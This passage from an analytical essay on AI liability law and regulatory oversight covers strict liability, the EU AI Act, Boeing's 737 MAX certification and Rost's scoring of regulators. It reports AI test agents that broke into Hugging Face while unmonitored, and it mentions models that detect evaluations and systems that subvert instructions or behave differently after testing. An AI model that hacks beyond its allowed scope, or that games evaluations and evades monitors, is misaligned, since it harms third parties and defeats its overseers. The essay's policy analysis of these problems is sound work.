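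OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened and would keep working with Bonta's office. At least eight other states were already suing the company, mostly over harm to people who used ChatGPT. In September, Florida asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. In November, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

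The California case had not been ruled on when IBTimes UK described it in November, and no court had decided who is legally responsible for the break-in. At the start of December 2026, the attorney general's and LASST's claims were still allegations.

### Keepers of wild animals

A person who keeps a tiger must pay if it escapes and mauls someone, however strong the cage was. American law applies the same rule, called strict liability, to blasting and crop dusting, because they are dangerous even when done carefully. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category. The rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a developer would be strictly liable if its agents hacked a hospital, but not if its delivery van hit a pedestrian.

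Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't have to prove what reasonable care is. That is hard to prove in this field because, as Weil points out, developers can't verify whether a model will do what they want, and the defendant holds the evidence. Strict liability would also encourage developers to look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk, even if a court wouldn't have thought of it.

He presents the Hugging Face incident as evidence because OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless" and failed anyway. OpenAI's August disclosures make it a weaker example. If the company could have prevented the attack by running a monitor it already owned, the incident shows what happens when a developer takes too little care, and is weak evidence about the danger that remains when a developer takes every reasonable precaution.

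It may also support his proposal. The public learned about the missing monitors because OpenAI chose to publish a 37-page report. A victim of a less forthcoming company might never find out enough to prove negligence, however careless the company had been. Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show who the agents belonged to and what they did.

Courts also ask how common an activity is and how much it benefits the community, and they are less willing to impose strict liability on common activities. Driving is dangerous even when people are careful, but drivers are liable only for negligence. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so Weil's argument works best if judges look at how models are built and tested rather than how they are used.

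Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a narrower approach. A developer would be liable for its AI's conduct if the same conduct by a person would be a legal wrong, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended it or acted negligently. The developer would have to pay however careful it had been. But because the AI is held to a human standard, the developer would owe nothing for a mistake that a careful person might have made. Breaking into another company clearly falls short of that standard, so OpenAI would have been liable for the break-in at Hugging Face.

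### The Hawley–Murphy bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a federal bill whose tests are knowledge and recklessness. In American law, a person generally acts recklessly by consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Both tests are harder to meet than negligence, which a person can commit without thinking about the danger.

Such tests condemn only people who deserve it, and a careful developer has little to fear from them, but they are hard to apply to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so a plaintiff would have to show that the company was reckless when it decided in July to resume testing. The people who had seen agents communicating in May apparently did not make that decision, and the people who made it apparently did not understand what the first group had seen. Both groups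 can therefore deny that they consciously ignored the risk. Some courts have let plaintiffs combine what different employees knew and attribute all of it to the company, but others refuse.

If liability depends on what a company knew, the company also benefits from not looking. Under such a rule, OpenAI would be in a much worse position if it had monitored the tests and ignored the alerts. A recklessness standard reduces this problem, because running a dangerous test without monitoring may itself be reckless, provided that somebody realised how dangerous it was. Strict liability avoids the problem altogether, because a company that must pay for the harm in any case has a strong reason to find out about it early.

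### Firms that cannot pay

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. OpenAI could easily compensate Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a power grid instead, the harm might have exceeded the value of everything OpenAI owned. Beyond that point, a larger disaster costs the company no more, so liability gives it no further reason to be careful.

Weil proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry liability insurance from the time they use a model internally, or even earlier. Most existing and proposed AI rules apply only once a company releases a model, and the July agents were part of an internal test. Insurance would give victims a source of money. It would also give an outside insurer a financial reason to ask whether the monitors were on, and the insurer could charge more or refuse cover if they were not.

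Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI agents. Insurers also depend on disasters happening to different customers at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in a week. Weil accepts that some risks are too large or too closely linked to insure. Nuclear power is a partial precedent. American law requires reactor operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, but it also caps their liability, so the public still bears the cost of the worst case.

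For risks that nobody will insure, Weil suggests courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the disaster the same conduct might have caused. Suppose a series of unsafe tests has a 1% chance of causing a break-in that costs $1 million, and a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, of which the company and its insurers could pay $100 billion. The unpaid part is $900 billion, and 0.001% of that is $9 million. Because a break-in happens only 1% of the time, a court would have to award $900 million in punitive damages for each one to make the company bear that expected cost.

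The award would be 900 times the compensation. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation or a different ruling from the Court. The amount also depends almost entirely on the 0.001% chance, which no jury could estimate with any confidence. If the true chance is ten times smaller, the right award is $90 million.

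### Research and open models

OpenAI says it runs tests like ExploitGym to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. If a company were strictly liable for every accident in such a test, it might run fewer tests and release models it understood less well, leaving customers and strangers to discover the dangers.

The objection has some merit, but if the company must also pay for harm after release, skipping the test saves it nothing in the long run. And liability would mainly deter tests like the one in July, because a company that isolates and monitors its agents properly would expect to pay very little.

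Liability may also discourage candour. OpenAI published its failures in detail, and within a few weeks plaintiffs were citing them in lawsuits against it. The next company's lawyers may insist on a much shorter report. Strict liability would reduce this problem, because plaintiffs would not need a company's admissions to prove fault. But it would give a company even more reason to hide that the agents were its own, if it could.

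Open models are a harder case. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can download them, remove the safeguards, and run the modified model on their own computers. The original developer can't monitor how it is used or recall it. Under the Rhode Island and New York bills, someone who modified the model to commit crimes would be responsible instead of the developer. But if a small firm adapted the model carefully and in good faith, and its agent broke into a bank anyway, the original developer would have to pay for damage done by a system it had never seen.

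If that led companies to stop publishing models, it would hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which was using open models to contain and reconstruct the attack before OpenAI got in touch. On the other hand, OpenAI expects open models to match the hacking abilities of July's agents soon, and the person running one may have no money or may never come forward. If neither the developer nor the user pays for the resulting break-ins, the victims will. A compromise would be to hold the developer liable only for dangers already present when it published the model, though proving which dangers those were would bring back much of the difficulty of proving fault.

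### What a contract can pass on

When a customer is running the agent, the developer's contract affects who pays. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 required individual users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" for their use case. The terms capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, so someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. A business that used the service under these terms also agreed to cover OpenAI's costs if its use led another party to sue. In 1996, Nissenbaum complained about similar disclaimers in software licences.

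These terms bind only people who accept them. Suppose a small accounting firm sets an agent to collect unpaid bills, and the agent breaks into a client's e-mail. The client never agreed to OpenAI's terms, so it can sue OpenAI, the firm or both. In California, AB 316 bars the firm from arguing in its defense that the agent acted on its own. If the firm has to pay, the contract limits what it can recover from OpenAI to perhaps $240. If the client also sues OpenAI, the firm may have to cover OpenAI's costs. The firm had agreed to check the agent's output, but the agent read the e-mails before there was any output to check.

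## Laws and regulators that assign oversight of AI

Like the accounting firm that agreed to check its agent's output, a regulator may have to approve something that its maker understands much better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets Boeing employees do part of that work on its behalf. In *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, the aviation journalist Christine Negroni reports from official charts that these employees' share of the certification work for the 737 MAX grew from about a third to nearly 90% in three years. In some cases the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA, according to an audit quoted by World of Aviation. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that auditors also found evidence of "undue pressure" on these employees.

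The MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* explains that MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing greatly increased the software's power to lower the nose during development but did not send the FAA the documents describing the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the FAA representative who gave the approval told investigators that they had not heard of it. The Department of Transportation OIG, which audits the FAA, found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, which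 killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019. The OIG also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with defrauding the government by misleading the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken this agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. A new deal in 2025 dropped the charge and required Boeing to provide another $444.5 million for the victims' families, pay a $243.6 million fine and spend $455 million on safety and compliance,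 according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the case that November, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors had also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. The charges against both Boeing and Forkner concerned deceiving the FAA rather than the decision to rely on one sensor.

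### How the EU AI Act divides human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that decides on welfare benefits, sorts job applications or forms part of many medical devices. The Act divides the duty between the provider (its term for the developer) and the deployer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's results, and disregard or reverse them. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider builds in the safeguards it can and identifies those the deployer has to add.

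Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, if the system appears dangerous, suspend its use and inform the provider. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public authorities.

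This division is sensible because the provider controls the design and the deployer controls the staffing, but neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its name-matching rule with a model trained on past cases and keeps the quota of a thousand decisions a day. The supplier can say that the screen has a working "reject" button, and the agency can say that it trained the official and gave her authority to use it. A regulator could reasonably argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but no court has yet had to consider that argument.

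The Act is more specific about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, one false match in 25 gets past both. But both are looking at a face that the software picked out as similar, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the true figure could be much closer to one in five.

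Some harmful systems are too simple to fall under the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably not have counted as AI.

The EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the national authorities the Act requires. Providers assess their own compliance for most high-risk systems. The delay could be worthwhile if governments use it to hire people who can check those assessments.

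### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies, including an early draft of the AI Act. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required that officials be free to overrule it, and some required the human contribution to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people to tell when the software is wrong, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. In 2025 he added a more practical reason, which is that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*).

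His second objection is that such policies make bad systems look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who approves each decision. The agency keeps the algorithm, the vendor keeps the contract, and both can blame the official when something goes wrong. The policy therefore comes close to legally requiring Elish's moral crumple zone.

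The experiments on diagnosis partly support him, but the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study improved on the suggestions they saw, and doctors can easily check a spot that software marks during a colonoscopy. People can evidently oversee some systems and not others, so lawmakers are wrong to assume either that they always can or that they never can.

Green's proposal allows for this. He would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. In the benefits agency, the director would have had to test officials and software together before the launch. A trial with 29 seconds for each decision would presumably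 have shown that the officials caught very few errors.

Robodebt shows how the second stage could fail. A cabinet committee approved it after officials had removed mention of the legal problem from the proposal, and a public review that relied on the same document would have had the same weakness. Green's reviewers would need to be able to check the agency's evidence, which brings back the problem of expertise. They would also have to decide how to handle updates, because a new version of the software may make different errors, and approving each version separately could take longer than the supplier needs to write the next.

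One defense of the AI Act is that a named overseer can at least stop a system, which takes less knowledge than judging its decisions. Rost argues that regulators can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal workings. Aviation authorities grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, long before investigators finished their reports. In the Robodebt case, several officials knew that averaging was unlawful but had no power to stop it. If the law had given one of them that power and a duty to use it, the scheme might have ended in 2017.

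Green could answer that the authorities grounded the MAX only after 346 people had died. A stop button is most useful when the harm is obvious and quick. If software wrongly rejects 1% of benefit claims, no single rejection looks like an emergency, and the overseer needs to know the error rate before she has a reason to press the button. The reply works much better if she also has the evidence that Green would make the agency collect. The two approaches are compatible, and an agency could test the arrangement before launch, then give someone the power to suspend it if errors rise above the level in the test. (Britain's Automated Vehicles Act avoids the problem differently, by no longer asking the person in the car to watch.)

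### Product liability when nobody can explain the defect

People harmed by a complex system lack the same knowledge about it that regulators do, and they usually have less money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate for this. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on the manufacturer's own servers, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Liability is strict, and it extends to defects that appear after the sale if an update under the manufacturer's control caused them. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. The directive allows courts to hold manufacturers liable for what a machine learned after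 its release, which Matthias thought would be unjust.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Disclosure may not be enough when the evidence is a neural network with billions of numbers in it. The court must therefore presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

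- despite the disclosure, the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity;
- she shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The manufacturer can then try to prove the opposite.

Suppose diagnostic software clears a woman's scan and she turns out to have a tumour. She sues the manufacturer, and her expert tests the software on similar scans and finds that it misses tumours in dense tissue three times as often as the manufacturer said. The expert can't explain why, because nobody can trace the error through the network. She might lose under ordinary rules, but under this one she has a good argument that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer would have to show that there was none. The rule helps her prove her case, while California's AB 316 only takes away a defence. It also puts the burden of proof on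 the side with more records, which is the opposite of what Robodebt did.

The presumption helps much less if the software works as well as anyone expected. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer truthfully said that its software misses 13% of cases, and doctors miss more, a patient whose case the software missed may have no defect to prove. She is in the same position as the claimants whom the improved benefits software wrongly rejected.

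The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. Lost wages count if they follow from an injury. Losing a benefit payment because software wrongly stopped it does not count by itself, nor does failing to get a job.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

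In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of those losses. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Under the proposal, a claimant would still have had to show fault, meaning that someone had broken a duty of care under national law. A court could then have presumed that this fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do. Courts could also have ordered the providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. Claimants could have sued deployers as well as manufacturers, for any loss that national law recognised, including financial loss and discrimination.

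An employer's software might automatically reject a job applicant because it has confused her with someone else, and the employer might not have monitored for such errors as the provider's instructions required. Under the proposal, she could have proved that lapse and asked the court to presume that it led to her rejection. People like her could then have made practical use of the deployer's duties in Article 26. She now has to prove that the lapse caused her rejection under her own country's rules, which may be much less favorable to her.

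But the proposal would have done little for the benefits claimant. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only advised the person who made the decision, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to a human act. An official's signature after 29 seconds might have been enough to take her case outside the directive. If so, agencies would have had another reason to keep an official who signs everything.

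### Who can supply the missing expertise

Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, but a regulator trying to prevent it needs people who already understand the system. Governments often have too few of these people, and several recent schemes are designed to find them outside government.

Illinois's SB 315, which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, relies on annual audits. In an ordinary audit, the company pays the auditor, who sees the records needed to judge whether the company followed its stated procedures. The auditor can report a failure but can't order the company to fix it. An audit could catch a lapse like OpenAI's in July 2026 if the auditor asked which tests the monitoring software covered. Audits are less useful when a company follows its procedures but the procedures are too weak.

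An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. An AI audit is harder to double-check than a pollution reading, so how a state assigns and pays AI auditors may matter even more.

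The FAA's arrangement with Boeing has the same weakness, since the employees who acted for the regulator depended on Boeing for their pay. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Congress has since allowed the FAA to penalize manufacturers more heavily for putting undue pressure on these employees.

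In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, where they could see far more than an annual auditor. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company can negotiate who pays the evaluators, what they see and when they leave. The evaluators have no legal power to stop a training run. OpenAI's limits on the METR and Redwood Research investigation show how much such terms matter. Evaluators who stay for years might also adopt the company's view. The House committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, blamed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing on this sort of "regulatory capture".

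Taxpayers fund government testing institutes, so the institutes don't need payment from developers. The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise to test the most advanced models, but it sees only what developers choose to share. Rost points out that it can't compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block its release. If a company refuses access, the institute doesn't have to tell Parliament or the public. A law could make testing mandatory, but none had passed by early 2026, and the government's update on AI that September listed no such bill.

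Even mandatory tests would have limits. Rost cites research in which advanced models could tell with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and he notes that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. An AI evaluator also has to think of the right question. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job, because they can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium without having to match the intelligence of the people they inspect.

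The White House accord of September 2026 gives the overseer the least power. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. They presumably pay the auditor and decide what it sees. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but neither the auditor nor the White House can enforce it in court. It could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises an audit and then ignores the results, a plaintiff can use that as evidence that the company misled people, a claim that is part of California's case against OpenAI.

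None of these overseers can order a company to stop. The FAA had that power over the MAX but did not know enough to use it in time, a case of authority without capacity in Romanchuk and Bondar's terms. The British institute has a good deal of capacity but no authority. A legislature could combine the two fairly simply by letting a regulator delay a release when an independent institute reports a serious danger.

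Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Companies could report, for instance, how much they rely on AI in high-stakes decisions and how often their AI systems try to subvert their instructions. A regulator would not have to find problems itself, but it would learn only about those that a company's staff had noticed and passed on. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would be unlikely to accept. With access to those logs and software to search them, a regulator might be able to check more of an agent's work than it could of an engineer's.

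### Scoring regulators for strain

Whether a well-designed institution can make up for knowing less than the company it regulates is partly a question of evidence. In his April 2026 paper, Rost compares several existing arrangements by asking the same six questions about each:

- *Legitimacy*: does it give reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept?
- *Accountability*: do Bovens's three parts (information, debate and judgment) all work?
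- *Corrigibility*: can someone outside correct or stop the AI system?
- *Non-domination*: can the people affected contest decisions?
- *Subsidiarity*: does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it effectively?
- *Resilience*: does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails?

He rates each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing, then counts the strained and failing ones. The table lists the cases in his order, from the smallest gap in ability between the AI and its overseers to the largest.

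| | Sentencing tools | FDA | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
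| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Strained or failing | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A sixth case, international nuclear inspection, serves only as an analogy, so Rost leaves it out of this comparison.

Sentencing tools estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The best known, COMPAS, is hardly more accurate than untrained volunteers, and a statistician could understand it if its maker did not keep it secret. The FDA oversees more than 1,250 AI devices, many of them more sophisticated than COMPAS, yet shows much less strain. Rost attributes this to the agency's design. The FDA has legal authority, decades of experience and the power to recall a device.

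Rost most wants others to copy the FDA's predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how its software may change and how it will test each change. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer needs a new review only for changes outside it. For example, a company might be allowed to retrain its software on new scans as long as the software still catches a set share of tumours. Like brokers' trading limits, the plan lets people make one decision carefully instead of thousands in a hurry. Rost warns that it would fail with a system that behaved well in the tests and differently afterwards.

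He infers from the FDA's score that good design can offset a gap in ability, at least for present systems. He thinks better design helps corrigibility and resilience most, because people can shut a system down without understanding it. Legitimacy and non-domination seem harder to preserve, because people can't properly judge or contest a decision they can't follow. But sentencing tools already strain both, even though they are easy to understand, so a large gap in ability can't be the only cause.

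Five cases are very few for conclusions like these. If strain simply grew with the gap, the counts would rise from left to right, and only one pair, sentencing and the FDA, is out of order. Of the 60 possible orders of these five counts, four have at most one pair out of order, so chance alone would produce a pattern this regular about 7% of the time. Without the voluntary commitments, the figure is three orders out of 12, or 25%. Rost himself says that four cases would not support even a hypothesis that strain grows with the gap.

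The ratings are also Rost's own judgment, and he knew the expected order when he made them. He says another analyst could reasonably mark the EU as strained on subsidiarity and resilience. That would raise its count to five, above the UK institute's four, and put another pair out of order. Rost adds that ranking the cases by the institution's age would fit about as well as ranking them by the gap in ability. The FDA has regulated since 1906, and the voluntary commitments date from 2023.

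Some of the cases overlap. The British institute tests models from companies that have also made voluntary commitments, but it scores worse on corrigibility because it can't correct a model and the companies can. Its tests are very unlikely to have made the models harder to correct. The rating describes the institute's own powers and is a poor measure of how well the two arrangements work together.

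The claim that design can matter more than the gap in ability therefore rests mostly on the FDA, whose low score may instead reflect how easily its decisions can be checked. The agency can often compare a device's diagnosis with a biopsy or a later scan, whereas a judge who uses COMPAS can't find out whether a defendant she sent to prison would have reoffended if she had released him.

A better test would keep the institution the same and change the AI. When Rost wrote, the FDA had not authorised any medical device based on generative AI. Once it does, independent raters could score its oversight of those devices and of older, narrower AI devices under the same law and powers. They would have to allow for staff cuts, because the agency has lost about 15% of its workforce while the number of devices it must review keeps growing.
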